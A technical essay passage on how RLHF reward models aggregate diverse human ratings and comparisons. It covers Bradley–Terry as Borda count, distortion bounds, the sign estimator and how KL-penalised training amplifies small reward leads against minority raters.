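Wang and colleagues say that they followed the practice of the original HelpSteer2, whose annotations were ratings. If the ratings for response A are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, the procedure keeps three 4s and records a 4. The mean of all five ratings is 3.4, which equals the average over all users, but the procedure discards the minority's rating before anyone computes a loss. The check for wide spread doesn't detect the disagreement, because it covers only the three remaining ratings, which are identical.

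This happens to nearly every response like A. With five random raters and a 20% minority, at least three raters come from the majority 94% of the time, and the label is then a 4. In the other 6% of cases, at least three come from the minority and the label is a 1. The average label is 3.83, as if the minority made up 6% of the pool. Cleaning a representative sample distorts the average here about as much as recruiting too few minority raters, and when a developer does both, the minority has almost no effect on the average.

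| Ratings used to train the model | Score for A | Score for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority is 20% of raters, no cleaning | 3.40 | 3.20 | 0.20 |
| Minority is 5% of raters, no cleaning | 3.85 | 3.05 | 0.80 |
| Minority is 20% of raters, three closest of five kept | 3.83 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Minority is 5% of raters, three closest of five kept | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Three ratings are too few to trim. Ratings of 4, 4 and 1 span three points, so the same rule would drop the response. The reward model then has to predict its score from similar responses that remain after cleaning, which are those on which raters agreed.

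Some companies filter for agreement even earlier, when they choose annotators. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-3 who agreed with each other at a high rate, 76%. Under such a rule, a person whose taste differs from the rest may never be hired, and the finished dataset will not show the disagreement.

It makes sense to do some cleaning, because some outliers are errors. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that ordinary users have no incentive to label carefully and may answer at random. Driss and colleagues had 10,000 examples that Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. Mixing these with genuine human judgments could make a reward model worse, especially when they made up a large share of the data.

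Random errors can do less harm to an average than removing a minority by mistake. Suppose 10% of ratings are random clicks, equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5. They average 3, so they pull every score a tenth of the way towards 3. A falls from 3.4 to 3.36, B falls from 3.2 to 3.18, and A's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.18. Removing the minority changes the lead from 0.2 to 0.77. Random clicks also make individual labels noisier. Collecting more data reduces the effect of that noise on the average, but it doesn't bring back a group that the cleaning procedure removes every time.

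This suggests removing careless raters rather than unusual ratings. A developer can give people the same item twice, or include a few items with obvious answers, and drop those who fail repeatedly. Someone who gives A a 1 both times is at least consistent. *Users as Annotators* also judges the rater, by showing each user responses from a stronger and a weaker model and keeping the labels of users who favour the stronger one often enough. This removes people who click at random, but it would also exclude someone who truly prefers the weaker model's style. Whether a given disagreement reflects error or taste is harder to tell. Researchers can study this in HelpSteer2 because NVIDIA, which at first published only mean scores, later added the individual annotations, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes with approval.

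### Comparing one person's 4 with another's

Even if a developer has recruited the right people and kept all their ratings, the average treats one person's 4 as equal to another's, and the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Neither assumption is obviously true, since some people give a 5 to anything adequate and others almost never give one.

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) connect this to an old dispute in economics about whether anyone can compare how much two people benefit from something. They add that developers sometimes calibrate the data for each labeler but don't always document it. Kirk and colleagues accept that their slider ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings, but they chose ratings partly because these express how strongly someone feels.

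The usual correction is to standardise each person's ratings. If rater $j$ gives response $i$ the rating $s_{ij}$, the standardised rating is

$$z_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}-\bar s_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $\bar s_j$ is that person's mean rating and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. Subtracting the mean corrects for people who are generally harsh or generous. Dividing by $\sigma_j$ corrects for people who use more or less of the scale.

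Both steps can remove real differences between raters. A person's mean rating may be low because they saw bad responses, or because the system serves people like them badly on every prompt. Subtracting the mean makes that person look as satisfied as everyone else.

Dividing by $\sigma_j$ can change whether A or B has the higher average. Suppose everyone rates only these two responses. Each majority rater gives A a 4 and B a 3, and each minority rater gives A a 1 and B a 4. After standardising, the majority's ratings become +1 and −1, and the minority's become −1 and +1, so the minority's three-point gap counts the same as the majority's one-point gap. With raw ratings, B overtakes A once the minority exceeds 25% of raters. With standardised ratings, the minority must exceed 50%, so averaging gives the same result as a majority vote.

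Standardising corrects a distortion if the minority's gap was wider only because those raters like extreme numbers. But if response A really is much worse for them, standardising discards information about how strong their preference is, which is the advantage ratings have over votes. A developer can't tell which is the case from the ratings alone, but could have everyone rate a few shared responses on which opinions are unlikely to differ, and use those to see how each person uses the scale.

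### Measuring preferences in money

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, replace the rating scale with money. They hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who gave over 25,000 judgments on pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset and Chatbot Arena. For each pair, the labeler picked the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The payments were hypothetical. In part of the data, the labelers instead measured each improvement against a reference improvement worth 1.

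The researchers then propose fitting the reward model by squared error, with the loss for each pair

$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2$$

where $w$ is the amount someone would pay to replace response $y$ with $y'$. If several people price the same pair, the best gap between the two rewards is the average price, by the same proof as before. The advantage over a five-point scale is that amounts have a meaningful size. An improvement worth $5 is worth five improvements of $1, whereas nobody thinks that a response rated 5 is exactly five times as good as one rated 1.

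In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on plain comparisons. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset. On new pairs, it picked the preferred response 51.6% of the time when trained with amounts and 51.1% without, both barely better than chance. When the researchers weighted each pair by how much was at stake, the figures rose to 56.7% and 52.8%. The version trained on amounts did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%.

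So the amounts seem to contain information about which improvements matter most. Labelers reported that the amounts took only 6–10% longer to collect. But we can learn little from the study about people who disagree. Each training example came from one labeler, and labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set that several of them judged. The researchers also paid bonuses for agreement, which gave labelers with unusual tastes a reason to hide them.

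Whitfill and Slocum say they want to learn a single preference, that of the model's developer, rather than combine the preferences of different people. They divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, and justify this with a theorem that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the preference it represents unchanged. This works for a single preference, but when labelers want different things, dividing each person's amounts by a different constant changes how much each person counts.

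Leaving the amounts unadjusted would be no better, because what people will pay depends on how much money they have. In the college-admissions example, a low-income student might benefit most from hearing about the Pell Grant and still offer less for it than a richer student offers for a better-written paragraph. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor, which is least plausible when a minority is poorer than the rest.

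### Exaggerated ratings

Averaging also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the minority raters learn how the company uses their ratings. They already give A the lowest possible rating, but they can report a 5 for B instead of their honest 4. B's mean becomes 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4, which ties it with A.

The majority can exaggerate too. If its members report a 5 for A and a 1 for B, the scores become 4.2 and 1.8, and A leads by 2.4. Once everyone uses only the ends of the scale, the scores depend only on how many people are on each side, and the minority loses the advantage that ratings gave its stronger feelings.

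Most paid raters probably have little reason to overstate their preferences, since they may never use the system they help to train. People who rate a product they use every day, or who belong to an organised campaign, have more to gain from it. The adversarial votes in Arena's data show that some people try to interfere with public ratings, although bots and pranks differ from a minority overstating a real preference.

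Using the median would stop the minority from raising B's score by exaggerating, but real enthusiasm would have no effect either. Standardising each rater's ratings has the same drawback, because a minority rater's ratings of A and B become −1 and +1 whether the originals were 1 and 4 or 1 and 5.

Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying a version of their method with a fixed budget. A rater who offered more for one improvement would have less left for the others, so exaggerating about B would reduce their influence over some other response. Raters could still show which responses matter most to them, but those who hardly care about any of the responses would have as much to spend as everyone else.

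## When feedback comes as comparisons: why the result is no longer the average

Most developers train reward models on comparisons instead of ratings. A comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much, and losing that information can change which response the model scores higher.

Take A and B again, but suppose the minority makes up 30% of raters instead of 20%. The mean rating is then 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 for A and 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3 for B, so a model fitted by squared error prefers B. If the same people compare the two responses, 70% pick A and 30% pick B. The Bradley–Terry model converts these shares into a difference in reward:

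$$r(A)-r(B)=\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85$$

A reward model fitted to comparisons scores A higher than B. Each minority rater prefers B by three points and each majority rater prefers A by only one, but a comparison counts every rater equally, however strong the preference. B therefore overtakes A only when more than 50% of raters prefer it, compared with 25% for the mean, and the two methods disagree when that share is between 25% and 50%.

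This assumes that raters always pick the response they would rate higher. Real people are less consistent, especially when they would rate the two responses similarly. Suppose instead that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with their ratings as the rewards. People with stronger preferences then choose more consistently. A majority rater picks A 73% of the time, and a minority rater picks B 95% of the time.

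| Feedback | Minority share at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| Ratings, averaged | 25% |
| Comparisons, with half the sensitivity to rating gaps | 28% |
| Comparisons, choices follow Bradley–Terry on the ratings | 34% |
| Comparisons, raters always pick the higher-rated response | 50% |

Inconsistent raters thus bring the comparisons closer to the mean, though a developer needs more data to average out their inconsistency.

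### Why Bradley–Terry ranks responses by Borda count

With only two responses, the model can match the vote exactly. With three or more, it usually can't match every pair at once, and instead ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the 18th century. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response drawn from the same set.

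To prove this, take one prompt with a finite set of responses. Assume that every pair is equally common in the data and that the model can give each response any score. Write $P(y\succ z)$ for the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the logistic function. With unlimited data, training minimises

$$L(r)=-\sum_{y\neq z}P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

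At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For the score of $y$, this gives

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z)$$

The right side is the Borda count of $y$ multiplied by the number of other responses. The left side is the model's prediction of that quantity. Training therefore gets every response's average win rate right, even where it gets individual pairs wrong.

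We can add ½ to both sides, as if $y$ also tied with itself. The left side becomes $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\sum_z\sigma(t-r(z))$ sums over all responses and so is the same function for every $y$. Because $\sigma$ is increasing, $f$ is too. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for hidden context as their Theorem 3.1. They add a small penalty on large scores, because otherwise the scores of two responses would move infinitely far apart if everyone preferred the same one. The shorter proof above follows Halpern and colleagues, who also trace its history. The equation for the average win rate goes back to Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, Ford did so independently some years later, and Daniels and Jech restated it. All of them assumed that the choices came from a Bradley–Terry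 model, with one true set of rewards. The result matters more for RLHF because it still holds when people disagree and no such set exists.

If some pairs are more common than others, the average for a response gives more weight to the responses it is compared with more often. The result also requires a model that can score each response independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues about linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, so other comparisons can influence the weights enough to override a unanimous preference.

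### When the ranking matches the mean and when it does not

Siththaranjan and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 gives a case in which comparisons and ratings agree. Take the gap between one person's value for a response and the mean value of that response. If these gaps are independent from one response to the next and have the same distribution for every response, Bradley–Terry ranks the responses in the order of their means. (The theorem also requires that small differences in the mean have some effect on people's choices, which is true of normal and uniform distributions.)

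Careless clicks and passing moods fit this description fairly well, but a minority's preferences usually don't. Anyone who gives A a 1 also gives B a 4, so the gaps are not independent. Opinions of A also vary much more than opinions of C. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only the order of the scores, and policy training also depends on the distances between them.

Comparisons can go wrong even when most people prefer the response with the higher mean in every pair. Proposition 3.3 shows this with three responses, here called X, Y and Z.

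| Response | Value to each person | Mean | Share who prefer it | Borda count | Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% over Y, 60% over Z | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| Y | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 40% over X, 90% over Z | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40% over X, 10% over Y | 0.25 | 0 |

(The paper gives the Borda counts as 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, because it counts each response as tying with itself. The order is the same.)

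X's mean is more than twice Y's, and X beats Y in a direct vote, yet Y gets the higher reward. This is because Y beats Z 90% of the time and X beats Z only 60%, which in a Bradley–Terry model is strong evidence that Y is better than X. The fitted model predicts that 54% of people would choose Y over X, but 60% actually choose X.

This time the method works against the majority. The 40% who get nothing from X are better served by Y, which few people love but most find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues consider this typical of Borda count, which favours broad acceptability over strong but narrower support. Critics have long complained that the rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones. But in the example with A and B, the response that the minority strongly dislikes wins, so a developer can't rely on comparisons to find a compromise.

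A better algorithm would not solve the problem in general. Theorem 3.4 states that no deterministic method can always recover even the order of the mean values from comparisons, and an example with two responses is enough to prove it. Suppose everyone values the first response at 0. If half the people value the second at 3 and half at −1, its mean is 1, so it is better than the first. If half value it at 1 and half at −3, its mean is −1, so it is worse. The vote is 50–50 in both cases, so collecting more comparisons would not help the developer distinguish them. A deterministic method has to return the same ranking in both cases, and that ranking is wrong in one of them.

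The solution is to collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues list several ways to do this besides asking people to give ratings or name an amount of money. Under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the population and how common each type is. Asking people for the best of three responses can also work. How long someone takes to choose also provides some information.

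### Why strong feelings count for less

Proposition 3.5 shows how the strength of a preference gets lost. The Borda count of a response can also be written as

$$BC(y)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(y,z))\big]$$

where $u(y,z)$ is the value of response $y$ to person $z$, and $F_z(v)$ is the share of responses that this person values below $v$, with ties counting half. The mean uses each person's value directly. Borda count first replaces it with the response's position in that person's own ranking.

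Suppose one person's values for many responses follow a normal distribution. Improving a response from average to one standard deviation above average moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Improving it from two standard deviations above average to three moves it only from the 98th to just short of the 100th. The two improvements are equal in value, but the second adds much less to the Borda count.

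In Siththaranjan and colleagues' college-admissions example, low-income students badly need information about the Pell Grant, but a comparison records only which response they choose. Because 80% of customers come from high-income families, the response that omits the grant wins by 80 to 20, and it would win by the same margin if the grant were worth ten times as much. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the information out, which makes its answers marginally better for most students but deprives low-income students of information they rely on to work out how to afford college.

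Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and they don't conclude that strong feelings should always count in full.

Because Borda count depends on rank, it also depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose we keep the 30% minority and add a poor response, D, which everyone rates 2. The majority ranks D below both A and B, while the minority, which rated A 1 and B 4, ranks D between them.

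| Responses in the data | Borda count of A | Borda count of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A, B and D | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| A, B, D and a rewording of D | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Everyone prefers B to D, but the minority prefers D to A, so each version of D helps B more than it helps A. Once D appears in two wordings, B ranks first. Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed, so their mean ratings are still 3.1 and 3.3.

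Voting theorists call near-duplicates like these "clones". Halpern and colleagues warn that they are especially common in preference data, because a language model often gives the same answer in many wordings. As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. The developer then has to decide how to measure closeness. Squared error on ratings avoids the problem if the model can score each response freely, because a response's score then depends only on its own ratings.

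Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the last row of the table, the majority could put A back on top by claiming to prefer D to B. B's Borda count would then fall to 0.30, even though no rater actually prefers D to B.

### When the label is a majority vote

So far, every rater's choice has gone into the training data. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers instead take a majority vote on each pair and treat the size of the majority as noise. The resulting ranking follows the Copeland rule, which orders responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

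With enough raters per pair, the majority vote always labels A as better than B. The data would look the same if the minority did not exist, so the gap in reward is as large as if everyone agreed. With few raters, the minority sometimes wins the vote by chance. If 30% of the pool prefers B, a majority of three random raters chooses A 78% of the time, and a majority of five chooses it 84% of the time. Hiring more raters for each pair therefore shrinks the minority's influence. If the developer kept the individual choices, more raters would only make the estimate of the true 70–30 split more precise.

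The Copeland rule has some advantages. It ranks X above Y, as the mean does, because X wins both of its votes, and rewordings of D can't displace A. But A still beats B, so the minority's strong preference has no more effect than before.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer can choose between Borda count and the Copeland rule after training if the model is trained to predict the share of people who prefer one response to another. Majority labels discard the shares that Borda count needs.

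### How much the average user can lose

Theorem 3.4 proves that comparisons can lead to the wrong ranking but says nothing about the cost. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost to the average user. In their model, each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses between two of them by an individual Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{user prefers } y \text{ to } y')=\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$$

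The number $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. At $\eta=5$, someone picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 99.3% of the time.

The distortion of a training method is the worst possible value, over all populations of users, of

$$\frac{\text{average value of the best policy}}{\text{average value of the policy the method learns}}$$

A distortion of 1 would be perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that another policy would be twice as good on average for some population.

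If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

In the proof's example, $\eta$ is 5 and just under 20% of users value response E at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining users value E at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses E, while the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time because their preference is weak. Every comparison therefore splits 50–50, and no method can tell E from the other responses. Yet E has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If there are many responses, a method will rarely pick E by chance, so it loses close to a factor of 2.5 in average value.

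Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't score responses, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy whose responses people would prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. This policy may choose at random among several responses. Without a KL penalty, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda count, and its distortion can be about twice that of Nash learning when $\eta$ is large. Gölz and colleagues also prove that this distortion is at most the square of the formula above.

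| $\eta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the better response doesn't show how much better it is. The threshold for A and B rose from 28% to 50% for the same reason.

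Limiting how far the policy may move from its starting point makes RLHF's worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\eta$, while that of Nash learning stays the same. Their proof uses three responses, F, G and H. Let $\eta$ be 5 again and suppose that 97.5% of users value F at 0.2, G at 0 and H at 1, while 2.5% value G at 1 and both F and H at 0. Nearly every comparison in the data includes H. F beats H 3.0% of the time and G beats H 3.1% of the time, so G gets a slightly higher reward than F.

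H has the highest reward, so this error would do no harm if the policy could switch to H. But if the starting policy almost never writes H and the limit keeps it that way, RLHF moves the policy from F to G. This gives a tiny minority what it wants but leaves almost everyone else worse off, and the average value falls from 0.195 to 0.025.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, takes a more favourable view of RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the starting policy writes. In the example, H dominates the data but the policy hardly ever writes it. Suppose no response is more than $e^B$ times as common in one as in the other, so that a limit of ten times gives a $B$ of about 2.3. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion grows roughly in proportion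 to $\eta B$. If there is no mismatch, RLHF matches the best possible distortion up to a constant factor.

These results are for a version of RLHF that clips rewards to keep scores from becoming too extreme. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down. The practical lesson for developers is to collect comparisons between responses from the policy they are about to train, because a public dataset of other models' responses may be a poor match for it.

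Low distortion protects the average user, but not necessarily a minority. Nash learning would still choose A over B when the minority is 30%, because A wins the vote. The average user loses little, since B is only about 10% better than A when ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. But each minority user gets a response rated 1 on the original scale instead of one rated 4.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list the developer draws up in advance. Their method varies its responses according to each user's groups, and compares each group's average with the best any single policy could do for that group. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under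 Nash learning. The system has to know each user's groups when it responds, so the method can't help a minority that nobody has identified.

### What the sign estimator recovers

The worst cases above depend on particular populations. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) recover the order of the means from comparisons by assuming that preferences are symmetric. This means that for every person whose values differ from the mean in one direction, someone else's differ by the same amount in the opposite direction.

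Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the response with the higher mean. Let $t$ be the difference between the mean values of two responses. For any one person the difference is $t+\delta$, where $\delta$ is equally likely to be positive or negative by any given amount. The share of people who choose the first response is then

$$g(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(t+\delta)\big]$$

If $t$ is zero, each person who leans one way has a counterpart who leans equally the other way, so $g(0)=\tfrac12$. Since $g$ increases with $t$, the vote goes above 50% exactly when $t$ is positive.

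The sign estimator trains the reward model to agree with as many individual choices as possible. It replaces the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which depends on the size of the gap between two responses' scores, with one that depends only on which score is higher. With unlimited data, it ranks responses by their mean reward across people. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, it also recovers the relative size of the average person's weights, but not their overall scale. A developer doesn't need to know who made each comparison. The error shrinks slowly, as $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

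Aouad and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF stays biased under the same assumption. For linear rewards and normally distributed features, it learns a weighted average of people's preferences in which those who choose more predictably get less weight. Someone whose preferences are ten times as strong as another person's has much less than ten times the influence.

The test of the estimator used language models calibrated to real users to simulate people, without forcing their preferences to be symmetric. The learned ranking differed from the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard RLHF. This is a useful improvement, but it may not hold for real people.

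The symmetry assumption is also hard to reconcile with a minority, because a population of two groups with different preferences is symmetric only when the groups are the same size. In Aouad and colleagues' example of RLHF's failure, a 70% majority values an option at 1 and a 30% minority values it at −3 or less, compared with a default worth 0. At −3, the gaps are the same as those between A and B. About 53% of choices then favour the option even though its mean value is negative, so the sign estimator would get the order wrong too. The majority's choices alone would keep the option above 51%, however strongly the minority felt. The estimator is better suited to a population whose tastes spread evenly around a centre, as economists often assume, than to one with a distinct minority on one side.

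### Choosing between ratings and comparisons

A developer who wants the average rating needs to collect ratings, because no amount of comparison data can guarantee it. Comparisons are still useful in practice because they can separate responses that get the same rating and don't require people to use a scale in the same way. However, collecting ratings and converting them into comparisons later may not work well. Wang and colleagues tried this in early experiments for HelpSteer2-Preference, and the resulting Bradley–Terry models performed poorly.

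Benchmark scores give little reason to prefer either format. In a matched comparison on RewardBench, models trained on the two formats scored almost the same overall. Regression did slightly better on hard chat questions and safety, and the Bradley–Terry model that gave strong preferences more weight did slightly better on easy chat and reasoning.

The choice of starting model can matter far more than that. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models, using both regression and Bradley–Terry. Replacing the popular Llama 3 models with the best alternative of similar size improved results by 3% to 14%. Their regression models predicted five attributes, and the researchers combined these into one score using weights chosen on preference data. The combined score no longer predicts the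 average human rating of the response as a whole.

None of these scores measures how well a reward model serves a minority. Each of RewardBench's 2,985 tasks fixes in advance which of two responses is better. This works when one answer is wrong, as in a maths problem, but where people disagree, the label can match only some of their preferences. If the benchmark included A and B and used a majority vote from a pool with a 30% minority, A would count as the better response. A model that ignored the minority would then score a point higher on this task than a regression model that had correctly learned that B has the higher mean.

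Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even an accurate reward model can train a policy poorly if its scores for the policy's responses hardly vary.

A developer who has both ratings and comparisons for the same responses can run a more informative check by using the individual judgments, before any cleaning, to list the pairs in which the response with the higher mean rating lost the vote. In those pairs, a strong minority preference may have lost to a weaker majority one, and the raters' written reasons, if the dataset has them, may help explain why.

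## What a minority loses in the average, and in a policy trained on it

In the example with A and B, B has the higher mean once the minority passes 25%, because each minority rater's preference is three times as strong as each majority rater's. More generally, suppose the minority is a share $p$ of the raters. If each majority rater prefers one response by $g_{\text{maj}}$ points and each minority rater prefers the other by $g_{\text{min}}$, the minority's choice wins when

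$$p>\frac{g_{\text{maj}}}{g_{\text{maj}}+g_{\text{min}}}$$

When the gaps are equal, the threshold is 50%, the same as in a majority vote. The more strongly the minority feels compared with the majority, the fewer people it needs.

The rating scale limits how small a minority can be and still change which response has the higher average. On a scale from 1 to 5, nobody can prefer B by more than four points, so if every majority rater prefers A by at least one point, a minority of less than 20% cannot put B ahead. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example without such a limit, in which a smaller minority prevails. 90% of people value one response at 0.5 and another at 1. The other 10% also value the first at 0.5, but find the second offensive and value it at −10. The offensive response averages −0.1, so the harmless one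 has the higher mean, as it would with any minority above about 4.5%. If people instead voted for the response they preferred, the offensive one would win with 90% of the votes.

### What a score of 3.4 leaves out

The mean counts every rater and how strongly each one feels. But a mean of 3.4 alone doesn't show who disagreed, by how much, or whether opinion is split into camps. With whole-number ratings, the variance could be as low as 0.24, as for C, or as high as 3.84, when 60% of raters give a 5 and 40% give a 1.

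The variance itself has two sources. Write $m$ for the mean rating of a response and $m_g$ for its mean within group $g$. A rating's distance from the overall mean is then $S-m=(S-m_g)+(m_g-m)$. Squaring this and averaging over all raters gives the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid g)\big]+\mathrm{Var}(m_g)$$

The cross term disappears for the same reason as in the proof for one response. $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid g)]$ measures disagreement among members of the same group, and $\mathrm{Var}(m_g)$ measures disagreement between groups. With two groups whose means are $d$ points apart, $\mathrm{Var}(m_g)$ equals $p(1-p)d^2$. For A this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 9 = 1.44.

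| Response | Mean | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| B | 3.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| C | 3.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

Knowing a rater's group would let someone predict that rater's score for A exactly, but it would not help them predict the score for C.

How the variance divides within and between groups depends on which groups the developer considers. Suppose the 40% of raters who gave C a 4 are the people who like long answers. Grouping raters by that preference would move all of C's variance from within groups to between them. So disagreement that looks like individual variation may come from a minority that nobody has asked about.

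A small minority can also object very strongly without adding much to the variance. If only 2% of raters gave A a 1 and the rest gave it a 4, the variance would be 0.18, less than C's. The average also describes a group less accurately the smaller the group is. In this example, the mean would be 3.94, which is 0.06 below the majority's rating and 2.94 above the minority's.

### How a small lead becomes most of the output

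How far policy training follows these scores depends on the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Write $\lambda$ for the weight on that penalty, which is $1/\beta$ in the formula at the start. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute $\pi^*$ into the training objective for a single prompt, which becomes

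$$\lambda\log Z(x)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The policy has no effect on $Z(x)$, and the KL term is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. Dividing the formula for A by the one for B gives the odds of writing A instead of B:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)}\times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\lambda}$$

The trained policy's odds of writing A rather than B grow exponentially with A's lead in reward divided by the penalty, so a weak penalty magnifies even a small lead. Suppose the starting model writes only A and B, equally often. With a 20% minority, A leads by 0.2 points. The trained policy then writes A 88% of the time at a penalty of 0.1, and 98% of the time at 0.05.

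| Minority's share of raters | A's lead in mean rating | A's share of output, penalty 1 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 65% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 25% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | −0.2 | 45% | 12% | 2% |
| 40% | −0.6 | 35% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

Training amplifies the lead of whichever response has the higher average rating, so the majority can lose in the same way. At a penalty of 0.1, raising the minority's share of raters from 20% to 30% cuts A's share of the output from 88% to 12%, although 70% of raters still prefer A.

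With a 20% minority, training raises the average rating over all users much less than it lowers the minority's ratings. Before training, majority users would rate the output 3.5 on average and minority users would rate it 2.5. After training with a penalty of 0.1, they would rate it 3.88 and 1.36. The average over all users rises by less than 0.08 points, while each minority user's rating falls by 1.14 on average.

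Training the policy also amplifies errors in the scores. In the earlier example, recruiting too few minority raters raised A's lead from 0.2 to 0.8. With a penalty of 0.1, that error reduces B from about one response in eight to one in 3,000.

Training also does nothing to favour C over A, because their scores are equal. If the starting model writes all three responses equally often, a penalty of 0.1 leaves A and C with 47% each and B with 6%. Replacing every A with C would raise the minority's rating from 1 to 3.4 and lower the majority's from 4 to 3.4, but the mean rating the policy is trained on would stay the same.

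These percentages depend on the scale of the scores. If the developer rescales ratings to run from 0 to 1, A's lead becomes 0.05, and A gets only 62% of the output with a penalty of 0.1. The percentages also apply to a fully optimised policy, and developers often stop training sooner.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the trained policy almost entirely ignores minority preferences. They stress that this can happen even with a perfect reward model. With no penalty, the policy writes the majority's choice every time, even if raters split 51–49.

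Their main concern, however, is the starting model. Suppose 80% of raters choose A over B, so a Bradley–Terry model scores A higher by log 4. With a penalty of 1 and a starting model that writes both equally often, the policy's odds are 4 to 1, the same as the raters'. If the starting model writes A nine times as often as B, the odds become 36 to 1 and B's share falls to under 3%. If it writes B nine times as often as A, A makes up only 31% of the output, though 80% of raters chose it.

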